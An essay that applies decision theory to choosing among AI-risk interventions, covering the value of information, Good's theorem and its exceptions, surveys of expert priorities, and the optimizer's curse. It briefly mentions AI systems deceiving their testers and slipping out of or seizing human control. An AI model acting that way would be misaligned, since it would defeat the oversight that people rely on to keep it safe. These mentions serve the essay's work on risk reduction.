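# When to stop deliberating about which AI-risk intervention to pursue

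## The choice among AI-risk interventions and the levels of deliberation

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose among several different kinds of work. These risks include criminals using AI to build weapons, governments using it to entrench themselves in power, and AI systems slipping out of human control, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. There is little evidence about which kind of work reduces these risks most, so anyone choosing can find a reason to think longer, but doing so leaves less time for the work. How much thinking is worth doing is partly a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and also a practical question for researchers deciding what to work on next and funders allocating their budgets.

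An intervention is a line of work that aims to reduce risk from AI. The main ones are:

- Alignment researchers look for ways to train AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them.
- Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the tester.
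- Security engineers protect trained models against theft and tampering.
- People who work on regulation draft binding rules for how companies develop and release AI, and try to get governments to adopt them.
- People who want to slow development seek agreements among companies or states to delay the most capable systems, or to halt work on them.
- Public advocates try to make voters, politicians and company staff take the risks seriously enough to act.

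Categories of intervention can overlap. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who wrote a series of posts on AI strategy, counted evaluations as a way of slowing development, because a company may hold back a model that fails a test.

Carrying out any of these interventions is direct work, while comparing them to decide which deserves effort is prioritization. Both take labor, and often the same people could do either. Owen Cotton-Barratt, interviewed around 2018 for the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, described prioritization as working out which kinds of safety work the field will have plenty of and which it will lack, so that resources can go to the kinds it will lack.

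### How informed people rank the interventions

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views that 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future) gave in February 2026. Respondents could pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

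A year earlier, technical researchers had been much more optimistic about their own field. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical work, from a list of 105, on two five-point scales: how much solving the problem would reduce severe harm, and how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would buy. All but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored especially well, while the specialists rated several kinds of security engineering as important but too big for $10 million to make much difference.

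These two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues left governance and policy off their list, so respondents could not rank advocacy above evaluations. The summit survey asked where *more* resources should go, so a respondent could think technical research vital but already well resourced. Both samples are also small and selected. Some of the top-rated technical areas had only three or four raters, and one critic of the summit survey guessed that the group it drew on represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

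The summit respondents also disagreed with each other, which is harder to explain away. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to favour spending more on the risk of AI systems seizing control than those who expected it later. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it much more. Another thought information security, biosecurity and nuclear security were the way to avoid a takeover.

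An argument from October 2025 shows more clearly what drives such differences. The Future of Life Institute had organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would hold until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, divided the field into people who want to win the race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. He had offered the statement to the heads of the leading US companies, and none signed. An OpenAI employee replied that he would not sign either. He argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and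 that a ban would probably push development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response to Tegmark, traces the choice between stopping the AI race and making it go well to beliefs about how difficult each would be. People who expect a race to end in catastrophe will tend to work on stopping it. Those who think a modest safety effort would probably suffice, or at least be easier to achieve than an international slowdown, will tend to work on making the race go well. The post also claims that far more money goes to the second plan than to the first, so even someone who places more hope in the second might do more good by funding the first. It gives no figures for this, but the reasoning holds wherever the imbalance is real. People who agree on how difficult each plan is may therefore still disagree about which to fund, because they have different beliefs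 about what others are already funding.

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. This requires a list of outcomes, a probability for each, and a common scale on which to value them. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not supply these. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

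The disagreements over AI risk have all of these features. Tegmark and his critic at OpenAI disagree about how the system works. Tegmark expects binding standards to produce powerful but controllable tools, while his critic expects a prohibition to produce secret projects. The summit respondents' estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They also disagreed about how bad disempowerment would be, and some said it need not be a catastrophe if human values survived it.

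### Four levels of deliberation

Someone who keeps thinking about what to do may be thinking about any of these questions:

1. How should I do this work? (Which tests should an evaluator run on a new model?)
2. Which intervention against AI risk should I pursue? (Evaluations, or advocacy?)
3. Which cause should I work on at all? (AI, or pandemics, or animal welfare?)
4. How much effort should I spend on comparing interventions and causes?

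The last of these is meta-level deliberation, reasoning about how to choose. ("Meta" has another use in this field, which can confuse. The author of Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?* describes going back and forth between "meta" work and getting on with the job, but the meta work there is building a community and training newcomers. That is an intervention like any other.)

An answer at one level usually assumes an answer at the level above, so a change at the higher level can reopen the lower one. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, for example, for some time urged nearly every technically skilled person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. A few months later they concluded that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers should switch to "buying time", meaning work that delays dangerous AI or makes companies more cautious. They believed about 20% were already doing this. A year's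 delay, they argued, gives an extra year to every alignment researcher, including the best, who might be worth more than 50 to 100 median researchers. Suppose this argument convinces a median researcher who is halfway through planning an experiment. She then has to decide whether to run experiments at all before she works further on the design.

The argument may be wrong. Larsen and colleagues discuss the objection that slowing the most cautious companies could let a less cautious one get ahead, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against their view. So the question of which intervention to pursue can reopen the question of how to work, and reopen it again when the answer changes back.

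A poor choice of cause can also undermine a careful choice of intervention. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a 2025 post about prioritization in the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), distinguishes ranking interventions within a cause, ranking the causes themselves, and directly comparing individual interventions from different causes, which it calls cross-cause prioritization. Within-cause comparison takes up nearly nine-tenths of the prioritization effort at the organizations in its sample. The post warns that an intervention can be the best of its kind and still be a poor use of resources. A health expert might carefully work out whether malaria vaccines beat bed nets and never ask whether the money would do more good for animals. Similarly, someone could carefully rank evaluations against security work without learning whether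 either does more good than preventing the next pandemic.

The choice of cause depends in turn on philosophical questions, such as how much weight to give animals or people not yet born, and these are less settled than the questions at the levels below. Tremlett (2025), in *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, observes that there is no neutral position in the meantime, since a person who wants to do something has to focus on some cause first.

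Findings at a lower level of deliberation can also inform judgments at a higher one. A cause can look enormously important in the abstract but offer few projects that anyone is ready to carry out, and *Doing Prioritization Better* gives AI safety as a possible example. An evaluator who learns on the job that companies ignore test results has learned something about how evaluations rank against other interventions, and perhaps about AI risk as a cause.

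Deciding how much to compare differs from the other decisions because it determines whether they stay open, rather than ranking any options. If a funder decides to spend another six months comparing causes, every grant that depends on the choice of cause becomes provisional for that time. The funder can also ask whether making that decision was worth the time it took, which starts a regress.

The division into four levels is only a convenience. *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, a post from late 2023, adds another level between how to do the work and which intervention to pursue. It distinguishes a technical strategy, such as having AI systems learn human values, from the overall approach to finding a strategy that works. One such approach is to hold back AI development until there is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and only then test cautiously. Another is to align each new capability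 as it appears, check the result, and move on to the next. Someone who switches from the second approach to the first is still doing alignment research, but most of their current projects may no longer make sense. The post acknowledges that the layers blend into something like a spectrum.

### Three ways of not deciding

Not having decided can mean quite different things, and they have different costs.

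Somebody may be gathering information by reading, interviewing people who do the work, or trying a small project. This takes time that could go to direct work. O'Brien and colleagues gathered information on a larger scale for their survey, which aimed to tell funders where money would do the most good. They began consulting experts in late October 2024 and published in May 2025.

A researcher may instead be waiting for information, such as whether a law passes or whether a technique still works on the next generation of models. Waiting takes little effort and leaves her free to do other things, but she can't control when the news comes or whether it comes in time. Governments face the same difficulty. The law firm Wiggin, summarizing an international scientific report on AI safety, describes what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly and evidence about its risks emerges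 slowly, so policymakers must either act on thin evidence or risk intervening too late.

A researcher who is drifting carries on with whatever she was doing, without inquiring further or waiting to learn anything in particular. Political scientists use the word in a related sense. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) defines drift as policy change without formal modification, which happens when a rigid rule stays the same while society changes around it, so the rule's effects change. A career can drift in the same way. A project that filled an urgent gap when the researcher joined may be one of forty like it three years later, though she never chose to work in a crowded area. In her work on life-changing decisions, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit contrasted drifting with deliberately opting for a course. The German abstract of her essay *Opting* translates drifting as *Getriebenwerden*,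 being carried along.

An interim decision is a choice that someone acts on now, with a stated plan for when and why to reconsider it. An observer may struggle to tell it from drifting, since in both cases the person keeps doing the same work, but someone who has made an interim decision can say what would make her stop.

### A researcher with 36 months

Suppose a researcher has 36 months before governments and companies make the decisions that matter. She can work on either of two options.

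Option A, for example a steady program of model evaluations, yields 10 units of value a month for certain. Option B, for example a campaign for an international agreement, yields 30 units a month with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. She doesn't know whether B pays off, but the answer stays the same for the whole period.

The expected value of B is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 0 = 9 units a month, slightly less than A's 10. Over 36 months, A gives 360 units. B gives 1,080 units with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.7, for an expected total of 324. If she has to choose today and cares only about expected value, she should pick A.

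The units are invented. Nobody can measure a month of evaluations and a month of campaigning on one scale of reduced risk, and the figures assume away a good deal else:

- Neither option can do harm. Larsen and colleagues warn that both alignment research and attempts to buy time can turn out to be net negative.
- Every month counts the same. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of alignment research with the help of advanced AI assistants might be worth five to ten times a year of it in 2022.
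- Other people's choices make no difference, so the value of A doesn't fall as more researchers take it up.
- The researcher knows the deadline, and knows that A and B are the only options.
- Her values stay fixed. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggests that ordinary decision theory may suit only middle-sized choices, and the big ones she has in mind are those that change the person who makes them. Three years of campaigning might well do that.

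The choice is probably most sensitive to the 0.3 probability that B pays off. The two options tie when that probability is one in three, so at 0.35 B would be the better choice, with an expected 10.5 units a month. A researcher working under deep uncertainty would struggle to say whether 0.3 or 0.35 is closer to the truth.

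## What one more round of deliberation is worth

The researcher with 36 months could spend some of them finding out whether option B, the campaign, would work. Suppose she can learn this for certain. With probability 0.3 she learns that B works, takes it up and gets 30 units a month. Otherwise she chooses A, the evaluations, and gets 10. Her expected yield is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 units for each month left after the inquiry, compared with 10 a month if she chooses now. The information is therefore worth 6 units a month, before subtracting for the time it takes to get.

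Few inquiries settle a question completely, so the general formula averages over what an inquiry might find. Write *a* for an option, *s* for a state of the world (B pays off, or it doesn't), *e* for a finding, and U(a, s) for the value of an option in a given state. Then:

- Value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)
- Value of choosing after the inquiry = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)
- Value of information = value of choosing after the inquiry − value of choosing now

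Someone who chooses now takes the option with the highest expected value. Someone who inquires first does the same after seeing the finding e, using the revised probabilities P(s | e). The formula averages the highest expected value after each possible finding, weighted by the probability of that finding. A perfect inquiry is the special case in which the finding reveals the state.

Only findings that change the choice add value. If the researcher would pick A whatever the inquiry found, the first two lines are equal, and the inquiry is worth nothing to this choice. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms allows only one other case where the value is zero, when the chooser already knows what the result will be.

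This excludes a lot of inquiry that feels relevant. Narrowing the wide range of risk estimates in the February 2026 summit survey could matter a great deal to someone choosing between AI and pandemics. But if a higher risk makes evaluations and campaigning more valuable in the same proportion, a narrower estimate won't help a researcher who has already settled on AI choose between them. She or a funder might still want to know the risk. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that an inquiry can still improve the inquirer's beliefs after the practical reasons for it have run out.

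### How long the inquiry can take

During a full-time inquiry the researcher produces nothing. If a perfect inquiry takes *t* months, she ends up with 16 × (36 − *t*) units, compared with 360 if she starts on A today. The two are equal at *t* = 13.5, so the inquiry is worth doing if it takes less than 13.5 months, or 37.5% of the time left. The percentage is the same for any known deadline. With 12 months left, the limit would be 4.5 months.

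Now suppose the inquiry is 80% accurate, meaning that it gives the right answer with probability 0.8 whether or not B pays off.

1. An encouraging finding can come about in two ways. Either B pays off and the inquiry gets it right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or B doesn't and the inquiry gets it wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The total probability is 0.38.
2. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that B pays off after an encouraging finding is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. B is then worth about 18.9 units a month, so she takes B.
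3. A discouraging finding has probability 0.62. The probability that B pays off falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, which makes B worth about 2.9 units. She takes A.
4. Her expected yield after the inquiry is 0.38 × 18.9 + 0.62 × 10, or about 13.4 units a month.

The inquiry is now worthwhile only if it takes less than 1 − 10/13.4, or about 25%, of her time. The same steps give the other rows below.

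| Accuracy of the inquiry | Expected yield afterwards (units a month) | Longest it can take and still pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 16 | 13.5 months (37.5%) |
| 80% | 13.4 | 9.1 months (about 25%) |
| 60% | 10.8 | 2.7 months (about 7%) |
| Below about 54% | 10 | No time at all |

The two options tie when B has a one in three chance of paying off. In the last row, even an encouraging finding leaves the chance below that, so she would choose A whatever she found.

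The stakes and her initial uncertainty are the same in every row, but the limit ranges from more than a year to zero, depending on how much of the question the inquiry can settle. So a researcher who feels that the choice is momentous and is very unsure about it has a reason to keep thinking only if she also has some reason to expect that more thinking will get her closer to the answer.

The limits are break-even points, so she should hope to spend much less. A three-month inquiry with 80% accuracy leaves 33 months at 13.4 units, or 442 in total. A perfect inquiry that takes a year leaves 24 months at 16 units, or 384. To beat the quick, rough inquiry, the perfect one would have to finish in a little over eight months. (All this assumes that she fixes the length in advance. Rules for sequential stopping let her decide as the findings come in.)

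### Good's argument that free information never hurts

If inquiry took no time or resources, inquiring before choosing would always be at least as good in expectation as choosing immediately. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, but others had made the argument earlier. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds it in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Skyrms reports a version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

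Good stated some of his premises and left others implicit. Skyrms and Pettigrew between them spell out the following:

1. The inquiry is free. It takes no money, and no time from other work.
2. The chooser has a definite probability for each state, and takes the option with the highest expected value.
3. Inquiring changes neither the state of the world nor what each option would achieve.
4. She is certain that she will revise her probabilities by Bayes's theorem and then choose the best option in light of them.
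5. What she learns is true, and comes from a list of answers of which exactly one is true in any state. (A fallible survey can satisfy this, because what she learns is that the survey came out a certain way.)

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each finding. For the researcher's 80% accurate inquiry it looks like this:

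| | Encouraging finding (0.38) | Discouraging finding (0.62) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 18.9 | 2.9 | 9 |

Someone who chooses now has to pick one row, so she gets the higher of the two averages, 10. If she inquires first, she can pick the best cell in each column, 18.9 and 10, which average 13.4. Inquiring can't lower her expected result, because she could still pick the same row in both columns, and it raises that result if some finding makes a different row better.

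The guarantee applies only to expected value. With probability 0.14 the inquiry's result is wrongly encouraging, and the researcher spends her remaining time on a campaign that achieves nothing, losing the 10 units a month she would have had from A. With probability 0.24 the result is rightly encouraging, and she gains 20 units a month. The inquiry is worth having because 0.24 × 20 exceeds 0.14 × 10 by 3.4 units a month, the same figure as before.

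Much deliberation about interventions gathers no new evidence. The researcher just thinks, or reads an argument built from facts she already knew. Skyrms extends the theorem to this case. He assumes only that she regards the change of mind beforehand as a way of learning, whatever prompts it. If she supposes that she will end up 60% confident of something, then on that supposition she is 60% confident of it now. Her present probabilities then equal the average of the ones she might end up with, and the proof still works. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves a similar result for evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain.

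Computer scientists apply the same idea to programs. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, describe the "value of computation", under which a further calculation is an action that a program should perform only if its expected benefit justifies it. Good had coined the term "type II rationality" for taking the time and effort of deciding into account.

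### When free information can do harm

Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem by dropping one premise or another. Only some of these exceptions matter much for choosing an AI-risk intervention.

The second premise requires the chooser to maximize expected value. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, argues that a rational person may instead weight bad outcomes by more than their probability. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version in which a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus r(p) times the possible improvement on that outcome, where p is the probability of the improvement and r(p) is a function such as p². For a risk-averse researcher with r(p) = p², B is worth only 0.3² × 30 = 2.7 units a month.

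She would turn down the 80% accurate inquiry even if it were free. After an encouraging finding she would still take B, which would by then be worth about 12 units to her. But seen from today, this plan gives her at least 10 units with probability 0.86, and 30 with probability 0.24. When the formula is extended to three outcomes, the plan is worth 0.86² × 10 + 0.24² × 20 to her, or about 8.5, which is less than the 10 she gets by choosing A now. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further and argue that, if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even as a way of forming beliefs.

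The usual reply is that such preferences violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option whether you learned that something was true or that it was false, you should prefer it before you know. Pettigrew derives Good's theorem from this principle, but he notes that many people's choices violate the principle and that we hesitate to call those people irrational.

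I doubt that this exception matters much here. The same researcher would accept a perfect inquiry because it could never lead her into a failed campaign. She values that inquiry at 10 + 0.3² × 20 = 11.8. Her aversion to wasted years also makes more sense for her career than for the risk she is trying to reduce. A funder who backs fifty such researchers can expect the successes and failures to offset each other, unless they all fail for the same reason.

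The second premise also requires the chooser to have a definite probability for each state, which she may lack under deep uncertainty. Some philosophers instead represent her beliefs with a set of probabilities. New evidence can then widen the set, an effect called dilation, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, among others, have shown that she may then pay to avoid free evidence.

In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and you can bet on drawing black, winning 3 or losing 1. The probability of black is 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. If you learn which urn the coin picked before you bet, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Someone who always picks the option with the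 best worst case would then refuse the bet. If she foresees this, she would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

A researcher could face the same problem. Suppose that 35% of past campaigns like hers succeeded, which makes B worth 10.5 units a month, compared with 10 for A. Half the campaigns were public and half private, but nobody recorded which kind the successes were. Once she learns that hers would be public, its chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. If she goes by the worst case, she chooses A. She would also choose A if she learned that her campaign would be private.

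Bradley and Steele reply that the problem comes partly from the worst-case rule. They favor a more permissive rule that excludes only options dominated by another option. That rule sometimes allows a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they note that no rule for imprecise probabilities does better. Dilation matters when choosing an AI-risk intervention, since sets of probabilities probably describe what people know about it more accurately than single probabilities do. Still, I think it is a weak reason to avoid evidence. If the researcher refuses to learn which kind of campaign hers is, she keeps her precise estimate of 35%, but the campaign is no more likely to succeed.

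The fourth premise seems to me the most doubtful in practice. Skyrms uses the example of a compulsive loser, who revises his beliefs correctly and then picks the worst option, to show how it could fail. But more ordinary failures are enough to undermine the premise. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people have good reasons to be uncertain whether they will update properly, and that this uncertainty can rationally require them to refuse free, relevant information.

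Suppose the researcher reads a well-argued essay about campaigns and follows its verdict as though it were 80% accurate, when essays like it do no better than a coin toss. She moves to B half the time, whether or not B is better, and her expected yield falls to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 units a month. That is half a unit a month less than if she hadn't read the essay, even if reading it took no time. She can't solve this by resolving to ignore such essays, because she can't reliably tell which ones they are.

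Failures of the fifth premise can look similar. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre, and a gamble wins 3 units if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. The gamble has a negative expected value, so you would refuse it. But suppose you can ask about the color first, and you will be told "rose or teal" if the handkerchief is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Either answer raises your probability for teal to one half, so you accept the gamble whatever you hear. A researcher who asks only campaigners whether campaigning works may be in much the same position, since every answer will probably be compatible with its working. She can protect herself to some extent by asking what they would have told her if campaigning didn't work.

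As for the third premise, an inquiry can change the thing it investigates. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who spoils a crime novel by learning who the villain is before choosing it. Wheeler says the traditional answer is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, and that the ordinary trade-off applies once the downside is made explicit. That approach is useful here too. If the researcher asks a minister whether he would back an agreement, she may use up the only meeting she was going to get, and she should count that loss when deciding whether to ask.

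Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it is evidence for, including things the act doesn't cause. In the standard example, someone predicts your choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. I can't think of a realistic counterpart in choosing between evaluations and a campaign.

### The probabilities the formula needs

The calculation for the 80% accurate inquiry used a prior probability of 0.3 that B pays off. Changing only that number gives these limits:

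| Prior probability that B pays off | Longest an 80% accurate inquiry can take and still pay |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | No time at all |
| 0.2 | 5.0 months |
| 0.3 | 9.1 months |
| 0.4 | 7.6 months |

If her prior is 0.1, an encouraging finding raises the probability only to 0.31, which isn't enough to make her switch to B. If it is 0.4, she would already choose B, so the inquiry can help only by stopping her from choosing B mistakenly. A researcher who can't say where in this range her prior lies might be right to spend most of a year on the inquiry, or to skip it.

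Even without a prior, she can limit how long to deliberate between two options if neither can do harm. With perfect knowledge, she would choose the better option in every state. Its yield is never more than the two options' yields added together, so her expected yield would be at most the sum of their expected yields, which is at most twice the larger one. Perfect knowledge can therefore at most double the yield she expects from choosing now, so no inquiry is worth more than half the time she has left.

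But real interventions can do harm, as Larsen and colleagues warn, and then this bound no longer holds. Suppose each option is equally likely to do 10 units of good a month or 10 of harm. Acting at once would have an expected value of zero, and an inquiry that revealed which options do good would be worthwhile even if it took nearly all of the 36 months.

She also needs to know how accurate the inquiry is, which may be harder to estimate than the prior. A laboratory can measure a medical test's accuracy by trying it on patients whose condition it already knows, but we have no comparable set of past AI-risk interventions with known effects on which to test a method of comparing them. A funder considering another expert survey like that of O'Brien and colleagues would want to know how often the areas that experts rate highly turn out to reduce risk, and nobody knows that yet.

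Finally, the formula sums over a list of possible findings, but the most valuable finding may be an option or a danger that nobody listed. Skyrms's version of the theorem allows for findings that the chooser can't describe in advance, provided she trusts the process that produces them. But it establishes only that the expected gain from thinking isn't negative when thinking uses no time or other resources. To decide whether to think for three more months or spend them running evaluations, the researcher needs to know how large the gain is, which requires probabilities for what she might find.

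## How to divide effort between comparing options and acting on them

The researcher with 36 months would use the result of her inquiry for one decision, her own. A field can use one result for many decisions. She should give an inquiry that is only 60% accurate at most 2.7 months. But imagine that a hundred researchers face her choice, and that one of them investigates while the other 99 run evaluations. When the answer arrives, all hundred act on it. The inquiry then breaks even at 32 months, because it raises everyone's expected yield by 0.8 units a month and uses only one person's time. (This assumes that the others hear the answer and trust it, and that option B yields as much per person with a hundred people working on it as with one.)

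So a field or a large funder has reason to make comparisons that none of its members should make alone.

### What one movement spends its comparing on

*Doing Prioritization Better* estimates that ten organizations in the effective altruism movement have the equivalent of about 198 full-time staff comparing interventions within a cause (89%), 19.5 comparing causes (9%) and 4 comparing interventions across causes (2%). The estimates are mostly as of March 2025 and are based on staff pages and brief conversations with some of the organizations. The ten are GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Rethink Priorities, the Global Priorities Institute, Open Philanthropy, Ambitious Impact, 80,000 Hours, GovAI, Longview Philanthropy and EA Funds.

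These are shares of prioritization, not of all spending. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, had about 39 researchers in early 2025 and directed $439 million in 2022. Even at $300,000 each, its researchers would cost about $12 million a year, less than 3% of that sum.

The figures are rough, as the authors say, and some of the classifications are debatable. About 45 of the 59 people counted as doing within-cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy are mainly grantmakers. The 32 people counted at GovAI study threats from AI, which is arguably an intervention in its own right. Leaving out both groups only lowers the within-cause share to 84%, so the imbalance doesn't depend on them. The 9% share for comparing causes is more fragile, because it would fall below 2% without the Global Priorities Institute.

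Researchers at Rethink Priorities suggest that the movement may be badly misallocating its effort and should do more of the two rarer kinds. They have a stake in this because their team does about three-quarters of the cross-cause work they counted.

One commenter objected that the split depends on how finely you divide the causes. Comparing farmed animals with wild ones is within-cause work if animal welfare is a single cause, but cause prioritization if farmed and wild animal welfare are separate causes. The authors aren't consistent about this. They treat global catastrophic risks as one cause, but count Longview's weighing of AI against biosecurity and nuclear risk as a comparison of causes. They replied to the commenter that narrow comparisons often don't add up to a broad one. You can know how farmed animals compare with wild ones, and how AI compares with biosecurity, without knowing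 how wild animals compare with biosecurity.

Another commenter defended the concentration on within-cause work because many uncertainties cancel out there. You can rank two campaigns for chickens without knowing how much a chicken's suffering matters. The commenter thought the same often holds for AI, where the better of two interventions may be the same whether human-level AI is 5 or 50 years away. That seems doubtful, because the summit respondents' spending priorities varied with when they expected human-level AI.

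Whether the present split is a mistake depends on how much causes differ from one another and how much individual interventions do. If causes differ a lot and the interventions within each are much alike, comparing causes should be most useful. If interventions vary more than causes do, it makes sense to compare interventions directly, whichever cause they belong to. The paper lists measuring this as future work.

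### An argument for comparing much more

A researcher built a much more radical model in 2022 and published it in 2025, warning that they might no longer agree with some of its conclusions. In the model, someone is choosing among *k* projects that look equally good and have unrelated values. The model implies that evaluating each project matters as much as working on the one that turns out best, so the person should divide their effort evenly among *k* + 1 tasks. With ten projects, direct work would get one-eleventh of the effort, or about 9%.

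If the projects' values are strongly correlated, the share for direct work rises to something like 1/√*k* or 1/log *k*. For ten projects that is 32% or 43%. The author also claims that people should spend more than half their effort searching for projects they don't yet know about. For comparison, the author guessed that the movement spent 9 to 12% of its resources on comparing causes. (That is a share of everything the movement spends, so it isn't comparable with the 9% above.)

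The author had little confidence in these claims. They gave the claim about ten uncorrelated projects a 40% chance of being true, and only a 25% chance of being true for roughly the reasons in the model. The figures were 40% and 20% for the claim about correlated projects, and 45% and 20% for the claim about searching. The first two claims assume that evaluation will identify the best project, which the author calls quite unrealistic. The model also leaves out harmful projects and mostly ignores diminishing returns.

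Much of the case for comparing options rests on heavy tails, meaning that a few projects are worth many times as much as a typical one. There is some evidence for this in global health, where *Doing Prioritization Better* mentions studies that found the top interventions to be dozens of times more effective than average ones. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI-risk interventions.

An example shows how much the tail matters. Suppose a funder has ten options, and picking one at random yields an average of 2 units of value per unit of budget. The table compares three ways the values might be spread. Under the first, a Pareto distribution with shape 2, half the options are worth less than about 1.4 units, but one in a hundred is worth more than 10.

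| Spread of values | Best of ten, relative to the average | Most of the budget that perfect ranking could justify | Best share to spend if each evaluation uses 5% of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto, shape 2 | 2.8 times | 65% | 30% (six options) |
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 1.8 times | 45% | 15% (three options) |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.4 times | 28% | 10% (two options) |

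The third column gives break-even points, like the limit of 13.5 months for the researcher's perfect inquiry. If the funder spends 65% of the budget on ranking, the remaining 35% earns 2.8 times as much per dollar, which only just makes up for the money spent on ranking. The last column gives the share with the highest expected total, assuming the funder decides in advance how many options to evaluate and can still choose an unevaluated one. Evaluating six options raises the expected total by 57% under the Pareto distribution, while evaluating two raises it by only 5% under the normal distribution.

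None of the shares in the last column exceeds half. When there are many candidates with Pareto-distributed values, and each takes the same effort to find and evaluate, the best share of effort to spend on searching and comparing is roughly 1/(1 + shape), or a third for shape 2. It exceeds half only if the shape is below 1, in which case a project's expected value is infinite. The 2022 model uses such distributions as approximations, and its author acknowledges that leaving out less extreme ones exaggerates the importance of searching and comparing. The "more than half" claim is therefore hard to accept as a guide to an actual budget.

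### Errors in the ranking

The table also assumes that evaluations are exact. In practice, the evaluator has probably overestimated the value of the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.

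The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They originally put the average disappointment at 0.22 when the true values were one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original paper raised the figure to 0.54. The chooser in that case picks the right option 73% of the time, so even someone who chooses well usually overestimates what the chosen option will achieve.

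Errors also reduce what ranking is worth. Take the ten normally distributed options again:

- If the errors are as widely spread as the true values, the highest estimate averages 3.1, but the option behind it is worth only 2.5. Ranking could then justify at most 21% of the budget, down from 28%.
- If the errors are three times as widely spread, the highest estimate averages 4.4 and the option is worth 2.2. The limit falls to 11%.

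In the second case, the funder would believe that ranking had more than doubled the value of the budget, when it had added about 12%.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back toward what the evaluator expected before making it. In the simplest version:

adjusted value = average + *w* × (estimate − average), where *w* = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

A funder might estimate the value of an evaluation program at 3 and a campaign at 5, when each kind of work averages 2. If the errors for evaluations are as widely spread as the true values, *w* is one half and the program's adjusted value is 2.5. If the errors for campaigns are three times as widely spread as the true values, *w* is one-tenth and the campaign's adjusted value is 2.3, so the evaluation program now ranks higher.

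Speculative work can still rank first after this correction. If the true values of campaigns were also three times as widely spread, campaigns would have the same *w* as evaluations, and the campaign would stay ahead. When all the options have the same *w*, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the funder should still choose the top one but expect less from it.

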